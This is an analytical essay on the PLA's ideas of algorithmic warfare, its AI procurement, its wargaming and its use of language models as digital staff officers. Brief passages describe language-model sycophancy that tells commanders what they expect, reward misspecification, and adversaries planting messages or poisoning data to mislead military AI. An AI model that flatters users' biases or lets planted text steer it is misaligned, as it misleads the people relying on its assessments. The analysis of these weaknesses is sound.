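By 2024 some Chinese engineers were treating algorithmic advantage as a training problem. Ma Jing, Liu Peng, Wu Jianxun and four colleagues (2024) published *Analysis of the Winning Mechanism of Algorithmic Warfare from the Perspective of Kill Chain* in a naval electronics journal. Six of the seven work at the China Ship Research and Development Academy in Beijing, and the other at a technology company. They applied Li Minghai's vocabulary of winning mechanisms to the kill chain, which they divided into six links. The standard American version also has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

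Ma Jing and colleagues acknowledged that decision-making algorithms are hard to train and apply. Recognition software learns from images that people have labelled, so engineers can see at once whether it has mistaken a tanker for a destroyer. A decision has no such label, and its quality becomes apparent only after the enemy has responded. Even then, a bad plan may have succeeded by luck. Training in simulated battles helps only as far as the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

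They proposed a framework for training and using decision algorithms link by link to close the kill chain, which means carrying an attack through from the first link to the last. Dividing the work should help because smaller tasks give clearer results. The overall aim also matters, because an algorithm rewarded only for finding targets might report every fishing boat and overwhelm the planners. Rewarding it for completed attacks would teach it to report the boats that matter.

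The framework was still far from working software. Five years after Li Minghai called algorithmic advantage the leading element of war, these specialists still regarded training decision algorithms as an unsolved problem. Recognition and decision-making are also at different stages, so evidence that the PLA has good software for finding ships does little to show whether it has software that can do the work of a command staff.

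### What the white paper and the strategy textbook took up

In July 2019, six months after Li Minghai's first article, the Chinese government published a defence white paper that listed AI, quantum information, big data and cloud computing among the technologies that armed forces were adopting more quickly. The white paper did not mention algorithms in that passage or name any technology as decisive.

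The white paper's sentence about intelligentized warfare is slightly stronger in Chinese than in English. The official English version, quoted in War on the Rocks, reads "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", while the Chinese phrase 初现端倪 means that the first signs have appeared. But the government also admitted in the white paper that the PLA had not finished mechanization and urgently needed to improve its informatization, so the PLA could hardly expect algorithms to bring it victory soon.

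The National Defense University, where Li Minghai worked, published the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* in August of that year. According to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, this edition has details on intelligentization that the 2017 edition lacked. Ideas like Li's had therefore reached the classroom within two years, although this does not show that he wrote any of the new material.

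Some foreign readers consider the textbook much more significant. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls it a "decisive doctrinal turn" and attributes to China the aim of "algorithmic dominance in warfighting". The article quotes no passage from the textbook containing that phrase, and elsewhere it calls the aim "algorithmic advantage". The wording appears to be Mayer's own, so it is poor evidence that the PLA had adopted algorithmic dominance as a goal.

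Mayer finds that the textbook presents AI mainly as a way to speed up centralised decisions, although it acknowledges that units need some flexibility. On this reading, a digital staff would help generals direct a battle in more detail, and junior commanders might have less freedom.

Hsieh Yu-lin (October 2020) judged in Taiwan's air force journal that the PLA was still in an early stage of observing, exploring and testing intelligentized warfare. This assessment fits the official texts of the time better than Mayer's reading does.

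### How much time an algorithm can save

Li Shihua and colleagues supported the case for speed by citing decision cycles that shrank from about three days in 1991 to ten minutes in 2003. They gave no source for these figures and did not explain when a cycle begins and ends, or whether each figure is an average or the best case. The 1991 figure looks like the time needed to plan a round of air missions, and the 2003 figure like the time from spotting one target to hitting it. If so, much of the fall comes from measuring different things.

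Even at face value, the series does not show steady acceleration. The cycle shortened by a factor of 24 between 1991 and 1999, by a factor of nine to ten between 1999 and 2001, and by a factor of less than two between 2001 and 2003. One reason for such a pattern is that the easiest steps are shortened first, and the remaining time depends on distance, physics and people.

In a hypothetical ten-minute strike cycle, detecting a target takes three minutes, transmitting the data two, planning the attack two, approving it one, and carrying out the strike two. An algorithm that made planning ten times faster would cut that step to 12 seconds and the whole cycle to 8.2 minutes, a saving of 18 percent. Even instant planning would save only 20 percent. Doubling the speed of both the data link and the missile would save two minutes, more than the 1.8 minutes saved by the faster algorithm.

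Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is 1 − *f* + *f*/*k* of the old one. Here *f* is 0.2 and *k* is 10, which gives 0.82. If software made detection ten times faster as well, the cycle would fall to 5.5 minutes, 45 percent less than the original. In this example, software that recognises targets saves more time than software that plans attacks, although Li and Zhao treated planning as the key.

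Planning would take a larger share of the time in a large operation, where staffs may spend days on a plan. If it took eight minutes out of ten, the same tenfold improvement would save 7.2 minutes. A digital staff would therefore help a campaign headquarters more than a missile battery.

Even a small time saving can decide whether an attack succeeds. If the launcher in the earlier example drives away after nine minutes, a ten-minute cycle misses it and an 8.2-minute cycle hits it. The new software could also raise the number of targets one planning team handles from 30 an hour, at two minutes each, to 300. But an officer who takes a minute to approve each attack can clear only 60 an hour, so attacks would soon pile up awaiting approval.

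None of this accounts for the quality of the plan, which mattered to Li Minghai at least as much as speed. An algorithm that found a much better plan in the same two minutes would be worth having. But better plans are harder to demonstrate than faster ones, because nobody can fight the same battle twice with different plans.

### Do the theorists overestimate AI?

Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi wanted to know whether PLA authors were overlooking the weaknesses of AI, as some American experts believe. The study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, appeared in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly.

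Takagi found that 132 of the articles, or 36 percent, discussed the military use of AI. Unlike Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, this count measures how much of the newspaper's military theory dealt with the subject. Forty articles recommended AI for help with decisions, more than for any other use, while 27 recommended it for unmanned weapons, 14 for operations to influence what people think, and 10 for understanding the situation on the battlefield. Takagi wrongly says that intelligentization did not come up at the 2017 Party congress, but the mistake does not affect the counts.

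Some theorists were more ambitious than Li Minghai and expected AI to take over command in phases. At first a language model would help a commander by finding similar cases in the history of war. Later it would write plans for reconnaissance and fire, then for whole operations, and finally it would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. One argument for this was that AI had already beaten 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam, so it might also surpass most commanders. But exam questions have known answers, and no opponent tries to mislead the candidate. Another argument was that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, became stronger by playing against itself without studying any human games. But AlphaZero also learned a game with fixed rules, which war does not have.

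Other authors, and sometimes the same ones, listed serious problems with data. Machine learning often needs labeled examples, but an intercepted radio message has no label showing whether it is a real order or a trick. Enemies use camouflage and deception, so true and false data are mixed. Large operations also produce many distorted and incomplete records. Several authors concluded that methods that had worked for speech recognition and self-driving cars would work less well in battle. This objection applies to the first step of Li Minghai's argument, because better algorithms do not clear the fog of war if the data are false.

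Similar doubts had appeared before 2023. In 2019 Wang Ronghui of the PLA's armoured forces academy argued in PLA Daily that machines could not match human creativity and that people would remain at the centre of the decision cycle. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily warned of an AI arms race. Li Shihua and colleagues, in the same article that set out their series of shrinking decision cycles, described AI as full of "black boxes", whose results nobody can explain or reliably predict. On the same newspaper page Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping, who wanted AI in strategic wargames, told planners not to let existing data, models and especially algorithms constrain them.

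Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and limits of AI and is betting on it anyway. The evidence supports this conclusion for the authors as a group, but it is weaker for the enthusiasts among them. Takagi counted how many articles recommended each use but not how many raised each problem, so a few cautious authors could account for many of the warnings.

One of the optimists' two replies was that large enough models gain abilities that smaller ones lack, as ChatGPT had shown, so judging AI by its current weaknesses would be a mistake. Progress since 2023 has strengthened this argument for general ability, but less so for the data problem, since a more capable model still has to work from the data the sensors collect.

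The other reply was that a new form of war may make old problems irrelevant. The PLA theorists compared this with London in the early twentieth century, when manure from 300,000 horses piled up along the streets and nobody could find a solution. The problem disappeared when cars replaced the horses. The comparison works for side effects of an old technology, such as the time clerks spend copying orders, but not for deception, because the enemy deceives on purpose and will look for ways to deceive the new machines as well.

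In a later article for Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei writes that PLA wargaming now centres on data and the "algorithm game", with AI systems that can infer the position of hidden forces. Chang recommends that the navy contaminate the data and set tactical traps so that the software produces wrong results.

Takagi uses two historical cases to assess the idea that algorithms will decide wars. In the 1920s the Italian general Giulio Douhet and his followers taught that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. But in the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Like Douhet, Li Minghai gives one technology the leading role and pays little attention to how the other side will respond.

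Germany's defeat of France in 1940 supports the PLA's side. German officers had begun to develop their theory of armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and it helped them win. The best defence of the PLA theorists is that an army that waits for a technology to mature may find that a rival has already learned how to use it, and writing and testing theories takes little effort compared with the harm of losing a war.

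The French example gives less support to the idea that algorithms decide wars. France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them to support infantry, and Germany won through organisation and method. If AI follows the same pattern, an army with slightly worse algorithms could beat one with better algorithms by training its people and organising its units to make full use of the algorithms it has.

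A more modest version of the theory avoids most of these objections. Jia and Wang, the civilian scholars who see AI as an improvement to informatized war, expect it to make individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, speed up the decision cycle, and let forces form networks without a fixed centre, which are more flexible and better able to survive losses. None of this requires software that can forecast a battle, and a failure in one area would leave the other gains largely intact. But networks without a fixed centre need commanders who let their subordinates act. If Mayer is right that AI is described in the PLA's textbook as a way to speed up centralised decisions, the PLA may forgo much of the benefit of such networks.

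## 2020 to 2024: procurement, institutions and shortages

By the spring of 2020, a few weeks after Li and Zhao described the PLA's future planning software, military units were buying AI products, mostly through small contracts. Over the next four years, the leadership wrote intelligentization into a five-year plan, and the PLA published thousands of notices about what it wanted to buy and from whom. Chinese officers and engineers also explained in their own journals why military AI was hard to build.

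### Three stages at once

In 2017 Xi gave the PLA until 2020 to finish basic mechanization and make major progress in informatization. A plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee set the next deadline in October 2020. Its communiqué of 29 October promised "major strides" in modernizing the armed forces between 2021 and 2025, as quoted in *China to deepen 'civil-military fusion' in 14th Five Year Plan* (Grevatt). In the same month, Xi called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, according to *Modernization of Weapons and Equipment in the Xi Jinping Era* (Chen, Chang and Wu, 2022), a Taiwanese military study.

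The legislature adopted the formula in March 2021 as part of the 14th Five-Year Plan, which is available in English as *14th Five Year Plan* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the defence part, the leadership told the PLA to develop "intelligentized weapons and equipment" faster and to meet its modernization goal for 2027, the centenary of its founding. The same part lists AI, biotechnology and new energy among the fields in which soldiers and civilians were to plan together. It does not mention algorithms, data or computing power, so algorithmic advantage remained a theorists' goal while intelligentization became part of the plan.

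In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Stokes (2024) takes "integrated" to mean that the PLA should advance in all three stages at the same time. This suited a very uneven force, in which some units had drones and data links while others were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones. A strict sequence would have made the more advanced units wait for the rest. But later stages still depended on earlier ones, since a brigade without networked sensors has little data to feed an algorithm.

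At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called on China to "speed up the development of ...". The Chinese noun, 力量 (*liliang*), can also mean forces, so the order may cover units as well as machines. In 2017 Xi had asked for intelligentization of the military in general, but this time he tied it to unmanned combat. He still set no measure of success and did not say who should choose the targets. As Stokes points out, an unmanned vehicle may have no autonomy at all, because an operator can control it remotely.

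### What the PLA bought in 2020

The first large study of PLA purchases of AI, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), began with 66,207 procurement records from 30 March to 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts that had been awarded, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent" and got 523 results. They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for ordinary factory machinery, which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the 18,354 contracts.

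| Use | Contracts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | A collision-avoidance system |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% | Software that processes foreign-language text |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | Fault prediction from a firm that analyses machine noise |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A system that sorts public opinion on the internet |
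| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A simulation service for a naval aviation university |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% | A database of targets at sea for training software |
| Other | 41 | 12% | |

Li Minghai and other theorists expected algorithms to win wars by improving command, but only 15 contracts concerned command and control. The product closest to their digital staff was the decision model for battalions and companies that the ground force ordered from the firm 4Paradigm. These units are far below the campaign headquarters where planning software would save the most time. CSET found that the few command projects with enough detail to judge seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them.

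The PLA may well have bought its most important command software in secret. Almost a quarter of the 66,207 records were confidential or secret, and the most sensitive programmes probably left no record in the sample. The air force had only ten of the AI contracts and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, had only four, but secrecy could explain this as easily as a lack of interest.

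Other features of the sample exaggerate the amount of military AI. A seller can call almost anything "intelligent", and the cheapest of the 343 contracts was for a $1,300 "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm detection system. The largest buyer, with 82 contracts, was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites. Some of its orders were for satellite parts that civilian customers might use. Award notices also cover a purchase only up to the choice of a supplier, so they don't show whether the product arrived, worked or reached a fighting unit.

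CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Equipment took about 41 percent of the official $209 billion budget, or $86 billion, and CSET's figure matches 1.9 percent of that. But the 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value. The 205 AI contracts with a stated price averaged $240,000 and totalled about $49 million. If the average AI contract was smaller than the average equipment contract, the calculation overstates spending, while secret programmes would push the true figure up. The estimate, which CSET calls a floor, is better treated as a rough guess, as is CSET's conclusion that China and the United States were spending about the same.

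### State groups, private companies and universities

The 2020 notices named 273 suppliers. Private companies made up 61 percent of them, subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises 25 percent and universities 9 percent. The rest were institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a few others. Most of the private suppliers had fewer than 50 employees, and two-thirds had opened since 2010. No supplier won more than four contracts. On these numbers, military-civil fusion seemed to be working as the leadership had hoped.

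State companies are more prominent in a later and larger sample. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They looked most closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, 55 were universities or research institutes, and 40 were state-owned enterprises.

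The 243 newcomer companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But where the notices gave a price, the 40 state-owned enterprises of the old arms industry won $243 million of the $387 million total, or 63 percent. Their average contract was worth about $747,000, against $170,000 for the companies and $161,000 for the universities and institutes. Contract value is probably a better guide than the number of contracts to who builds the larger systems, though more than a quarter of the notices gave no price.

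China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. One of its institutes in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing military ties, won 114. Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities, won 7 and 15. The most successful of the 243 companies was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts for products such as speech translation and decision support. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives remained among its owners.

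All three groups won just over 60 percent of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, which McFaul and colleagues see as a sign of real competition. This evidence is weak because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so a small company that regularly came fifth would not be recorded as losing. The researchers acknowledge this gap and add that some of the companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

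The PLA published 1,249 AI-related award notices from May to December 2024, up 20 percent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (the study reports a 16 percent rise). Their stated value rose by 12.5 percent. Neither year's figures are comparable with those for 2020, because the two studies defined AI differently and covered different buyers.

Award notices name the winner but give few details of the product, which the earlier requests describe more fully. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and found that the PLA wanted decision-support software at every level. One request was for help for operational commanders planning a response to major events, another was for a forecast of how certain kinds of events would develop, and a third was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over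 distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to combine data from different sensors to find ships and submarines. The PLA also asked for systems to produce and detect faked videos.

These requests resemble Li and Zhao's scheme much more than the 2020 contracts do. They are also further from working equipment, because a request shows only that some office wanted a product. None was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check how typical the examples are.

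### The organisations behind the purchases

The Academy of Military Sciences employs both theorists and engineers. After the military reforms that began in 2015, the leadership told it to combine new technology with new ideas about how to fight. Its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology has one research centre for AI and another for unmanned systems. In the 2020 sample, the academy placed 34 AI contracts, more than twice as many as the air force and Rocket Force together. One was for software to simulate intelligent satellites and another for a platform that tests code automatically. Authors such as Yuan Yun, who wanted to give AI command authority in missile defence, worked for an organisation that could also commission experiments.

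The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and does technical research, while the National Defense University educates senior officers. The services' own academies buy software for their specialities. The navy's submarine academy, for example, ordered signal-processing software that cancels interference.

The Strategic Support Force was the most active buyer of AI among the services. The leadership created it at the end of 2015 to bring together space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. It placed 65 of the 343 AI contracts in 2020, including orders for satellite-image analysis, underwater vehicles and an early-warning system for cyberattacks. In February 2024 Stokes told the American commission that the force appeared to control most of the resources and authority for developing AI in the PLA.

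Two months later the leadership abolished it and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. The last of these manages the networks that the whole PLA uses. Placing them under a separate organisation might help data move between the services, since no single service would own the network. But much of the data comes from satellites, which went to a different force. Software that combines satellite images with intercepted signals may now need the agreement of two or three organisations instead of one.

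### Wargames in place of battles

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has almost no recent combat data. Computer wargames can supply a substitute. The computer records each turn's unit positions, orders and results, and who wins the game. A learning program starts by giving almost random orders. After each game, it becomes a little more likely to repeat orders that came before a win and less likely to repeat those that came before a loss. Over thousands of games, luck roughly cancels out and the program comes to favor the orders that help.

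This method is attractive mainly because it is fast. If a game takes one minute, 100 computers can play 144,000 games in a day, which would take a staff college almost 400 years at one game a day. Games between officers produce a second kind of record, which a program can study to imitate how people command.

Chen Hangui of the PLA's Army Command College regards wargames as one of the main military uses of AI, because they let an army test and improve its plans. The company DataExa sells a simulator called AlphaWar, which takes its name and approach from AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned to play the computer game StarCraft. Some Chinese wargaming has been less advanced. In 2019, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control used an $80 commercial game to simulate a war in the Taiwan Strait, according to CSET.

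In September 2017, CASIA-Prophet 1.0, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, defeated human teams by seven games to one in a national wargaming competition. In June 2021, Chinese media reported that an AI system had beaten a top PLA pilot in a simulated dogfight. The wargame result is more relevant to command because it involved directing several units. A dogfight between two aircraft depends more on reflexes and precise flying, in which a computer has an obvious advantage. That advantage is larger if the simulator gives the program the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to find with its own sensors.

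Both contests showed that a program could learn the rules of a simulation better than its human opponents. But the simulation's designers may have misjudged how weapons and the enemy behave in a real battle. Suppose they assume that a missile hits its target 80 percent of the time when the true figure is 50 percent. In the simulation, two missiles destroy a target 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.2²), so the program learns that two are enough. In a real war, two missiles would destroy it only 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.5²). Playing more games would not reveal the mistake, because every game uses the same wrong figure.

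Test firings can improve the estimates for a missile, but mistakes about the simulated enemy are harder to correct because no test can establish how an American admiral would react to losing a ship. The games are therefore most useful for comparing plans under stated assumptions and for finding weaknesses that a staff can check by other means. They are much less useful for making the accurate forecasts that Li Minghai wanted.

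### What Chinese experts said was missing

Chinese specialists discussed such problems openly. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 130 on military AI, 59 of which described obstacles to building or using it. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had authors from elsewhere or gave no affiliation.

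The method has some weaknesses. Chinese authors can harm their careers by criticising the PLA, so Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA lacked it. This is reasonable, but an engineer may also recommend better data links because the engineer's institute sells them. The search combined AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which was likely to find authors who worry about escalation, so it is unsurprising that most of them thought AI could make war between major powers more likely. Their practical complaints are more informative because the search terms did not favour such complaints.

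Many of these complaints concern observation, the first step of Li and Zhao's cycle. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors but that their quality is well below the best foreign ones. Others reported that sensors have trouble telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters and perform poorly under the sea. Decoys and camouflage can also fool them. Some authors proposed using large numbers of sensors to make up for their low quality, for example by combining satellites with many underwater listening devices. That could help detect a submarine that one device would miss, but it would also produce far more data to transmit and process.

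The PLA did not manage its existing data well either. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy explained that some military data existed only on paper, so other units could not use it to train software. Exercises produced records but lacked the scale and intensity of combat. Several authors wanted programs that learn from few examples, or that train on a related civilian task before adapting to a military one. Others wanted to put human expertise into a form machines can use. These methods reduce the number of examples a program needs, but engineers would still need realistic ones to check the result.

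Good data also has to reach the computer in time. Drones were sending more and more video over links with limited capacity, which jamming could cut. Some authors said that it was often "impossible" to send data from a vehicle to a processing centre in real time. Radio hardly works under water, where long-distance communication is very limited. One answer was to build better networks, and another was to give machines more autonomy so that they would depend less on communications. Cyberattacks were another worry, because an enemy who changes the training data can cause errors that appear only in battle, and an army may not know that anyone has broken into its network.

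A shortage of common standards made these problems worse. If two manufacturers record positions or times differently, somebody has to convert the data before a program can combine it. Authors described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions" and asked for shared rules on data, algorithms, communications and testing. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi had asked for unified standards several years earlier, so military-civil fusion had evidently not solved the problem, and may have added to it by bringing in hundreds of small suppliers.

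The authors thought trust depended on testing but saw no way to test completely. Nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A drone that works alone can fail in a swarm, so engineers have to test the single machine first and then the group. Without convincing tests, a commander has little reason to accept software recommendations that come without an explanation. Some authors also warned that relying too much on the software could lead to unintended escalation.

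Most of the authors believed that the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. He found that the two militaries shared many difficulties, including untrustworthy software and vulnerable networks, but that problems with data, sensors, standards and testing might be especially serious for the PLA. The PLA's purchases in 2023 and 2024 support this diagnosis, since they addressed weaknesses its own experts had named. Besides the data system from Nanjing, it ordered a module from Beijing Jiaotong University to analyse uncertainty in programs that learn by trial and error, and software from Tsinghua that generates false targets to test drones. The notices do not show whether the work succeeded.

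### The chip controls of October 2022

Computing power received less attention in these articles, most of which appeared before the US government restricted China's supply of advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department said that such chips helped China improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, as well as its autonomous military systems. American officials were trying to deny the PLA much the same benefits that its theorists expected from algorithms.

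The rule required a licence for chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its connection runs at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast but had a connection of 400 gigabytes a second, and could sell it in China until Washington tightened the rule a year later.

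The department also restricted supercomputer parts, the machines that make advanced chips, and the help Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. Without those measures, China could have replaced the missing imports sooner by producing similar chips.

The countrywide rule addressed a weakness that the procurement research had exposed. Earlier American controls relied largely on lists of named organisations, but only 22 of the 273 suppliers in the 2020 sample, or 8 percent, were on any of the main lists. Some suppliers' business was importing foreign equipment and reselling it to the defence industry. A small, new company is unlikely to be on a list, but under the countrywide rule it still cannot legally import a controlled chip without a licence.

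The controls could do little about the kind of software the PLA was buying in 2020. Nanjing Glaucus-Tech, which supplied the Strategic Support Force with a system for processing text in several languages, used Nvidia's P40 chip in its products. The P40 performs about 47 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 47 by 8 gives a score of 376, less than a tenth of the rule's limit. Programs that recognise speech or ships can run on such chips. The rule targeted the training of much larger models and the supercomputers that weapons designers use.

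The PLA can also benefit from restricted chips without owning any, because once a civilian company has trained a model, the PLA can adapt and run it with far less computing power than the training took. Probasco and colleagues found evidence in the 2023 and 2024 requests that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American chips.

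## 2025 and 2026: language models, the new five-year plan and the lesson of the Iran war

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, can run the model without its developer. Other Chinese companies have released strong models in the same way. With these models, the PLA could cheaply build something like the digital staff that Li Minghai imagined in 2019. A year later the United States used AI heavily in a war with Iran, and Chinese officers treated it as a test of their theories.

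### What a downloadable model gives an army

An army cannot safely enter questions about its plans on a company's website. If a model's weights are open, the army can copy the model onto a computer with no outside connection, train it further on its own manuals and reports, and keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government later decides.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. R1 has 671 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, so an army needs nine 80-gigabyte chips, such as the larger version of Nvidia's A100, just to hold them. DeepSeek also released smaller models, including one with 32 billion weights. Rounded to half a byte each, these weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a single P40, the older chip that a supplier to the Strategic Support Force used in its products. The smaller model would answer slowly and make more mistakes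 than R1, but a brigade could carry it in a vehicle.

Taiwan and the United States can download the same model, and if both sides use it, neither gains an algorithmic advantage from it. An advantage would have to come from better data, better connections to sensors and weapons, or officers who know when to distrust the model's answers.

Chinese military researchers were working on language models before R1 appeared, including some at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an, which trains officers for a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission. Gao, Shen and colleagues there surveyed ways of adapting large models and designed typical military tasks for them in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (2024). The same laboratory built a system called Aiwu to support commanders. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe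 giving it specialised military text and report that it was better at understanding military terms in particular tasks and at handling different kinds of input. They also extended it to pass instructions to manned and unmanned vehicles. The paper is good evidence that they built a prototype, but they tested it on their own cases, so it is weak evidence of anything more.

A bolder claim circulated in April 2026. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), researchers linked to the PLA and the National University of Defense Technology had deployed an AI agent, a program that carries out several steps of a task on its own, at battalion level. The researchers published in the journal Command Control and Simulation, and their agent reportedly made decisions 43 percent faster than human commanders. That could mean a ten-minute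 decision takes 5.7 minutes (43 percent less time) or seven minutes (1.43 times the speed). The figure doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. The report that the agent is already in service is also second-hand, and a journal paper about a system doesn't show that a battalion relies on it.

Papers are also slow to appear. *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) proposes using language models, together with methods for separating cause from coincidence, to analyse the large amounts of data from tests of military AI. This would address the testing problem that Chinese experts had complained about for years. But the journal received the paper in January 2024 and published it in May 2026, so it describes what two researchers thought feasible a year before R1. The procurement requests of 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of use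 outside laboratories. Probasco and colleagues found signs in them that the PLA was already using Chinese language models.

### Where a language model would fit in a headquarters

Suppose a brigade headquarters receives 400 reports in one night and has to move its tanks across a river by morning. A language model could translate intercepted messages, summarise the rest and list every report that mentions a bridge, with a link to the original. When an officer asks whether a bridge can carry a tank, the model should look up the engineers' records, because its answer may otherwise contain a made-up figure. It could then draft the movement order in the required format. A separate program would calculate routes and timings, and an officer would check the draft before the commander signed it.

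At one minute a report, an officer would need six hours and 40 minutes to read all 400. Checking 20 that the model has picked out would take 20 minutes. This saves much more time than the planning software in the ten-minute strike cycle could, and the time saved is in reading rather than deciding. But nobody reads the other 380 reports, so if the model misses the one about mines on the far bank, the staff has no reason to look for it. An enemy who knows that a model is screening the traffic can also plant messages to mislead it.

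In June 2026, PLA Daily described language models that alter facts to suit a user's biases as a "severe threat" and called for action against them (Liu Zhen, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so models learn to flatter.

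The fault matters more in a headquarters than in an office. A general who asks for an assessment and mentions that he expects a landing in the north may get one that supports his view. Subordinates in a strict hierarchy already have reasons to agree with him. A staff could test for the fault by having two officers ask the same question while stating opposite views. If the assessment changes with the stated view, the staff should not use it.

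### A unit's own programmers and a quieter command post

In July 2026 PLA Daily carried several reports on units using such tools. One on 19 July, headlined "The algorithm of the 'digital staff officer' has been upgraded" (“数智参谋”的算法升级了), described a senior engineer surnamed Sima watching code scroll down a screen late at night in a unit's "digital intelligence studio".

The mud is the most informative detail because an engineer who goes out on an exercise can see where the software failed and change it that week, whereas a contractor working from a written complaint may need months. But if every unit revises its own programs, the PLA will find it harder to get the common standards that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi and many engineers have asked for.

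Training data is another problem for any such studio, because its engineers depend on what their own unit records. If a brigade trains for years against the same opposing force on the same range, its software will learn to beat that force on that range, and every exercise will seem to confirm that the software works. Data from other units would help if the formats matched and those units were willing to share.

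PLA Daily's report of 20 July describes a finished system more fully. A reporter visiting a command post during an exercise found it almost silent, where telephones used to ring and officers used to shout into radios. An engineer surnamed Zhang said the team had asked units what data they needed, then connected the separate sources to a single platform. A photograph with the article shows soldiers gathering data for the platform in the field.

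One commander recalled a mountain exercise several years earlier in which hidden guns pinned down an assault group as soon as it attacked. The staff called repeatedly for artillery and sent papers by messenger, but by the time they had collected information on the weather, the available guns and the positions of neighbouring units, it was too late. In a more recent simulated drill, an enemy firing position moved. The system detected the move, marked it and sent the data to the officers concerned. The commander adjusted the plan with a few keystrokes, and it went straight to the front-line terminals.

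The reporter describes this as a shift from "people looking for data" to "data looking for people". The system selects information for each officer based on the officer's job and the stage of the operation. During a jamming drill, it also moved a blocked link to a backup frequency without losing contact.

Another commander listed the old steps for striking a valuable target: find, report, verify, calculate, ask for instructions, approve, issue the order and transmit it. The new system speeds up most of these. But asking and approving depend on who has the authority to fire, and the PLA can shorten them only by letting someone lower in the chain of command decide. In the commander's account, the order still goes out only after a person has judged the situation. The article calls the cycle "noticeably" shorter but gives no times.

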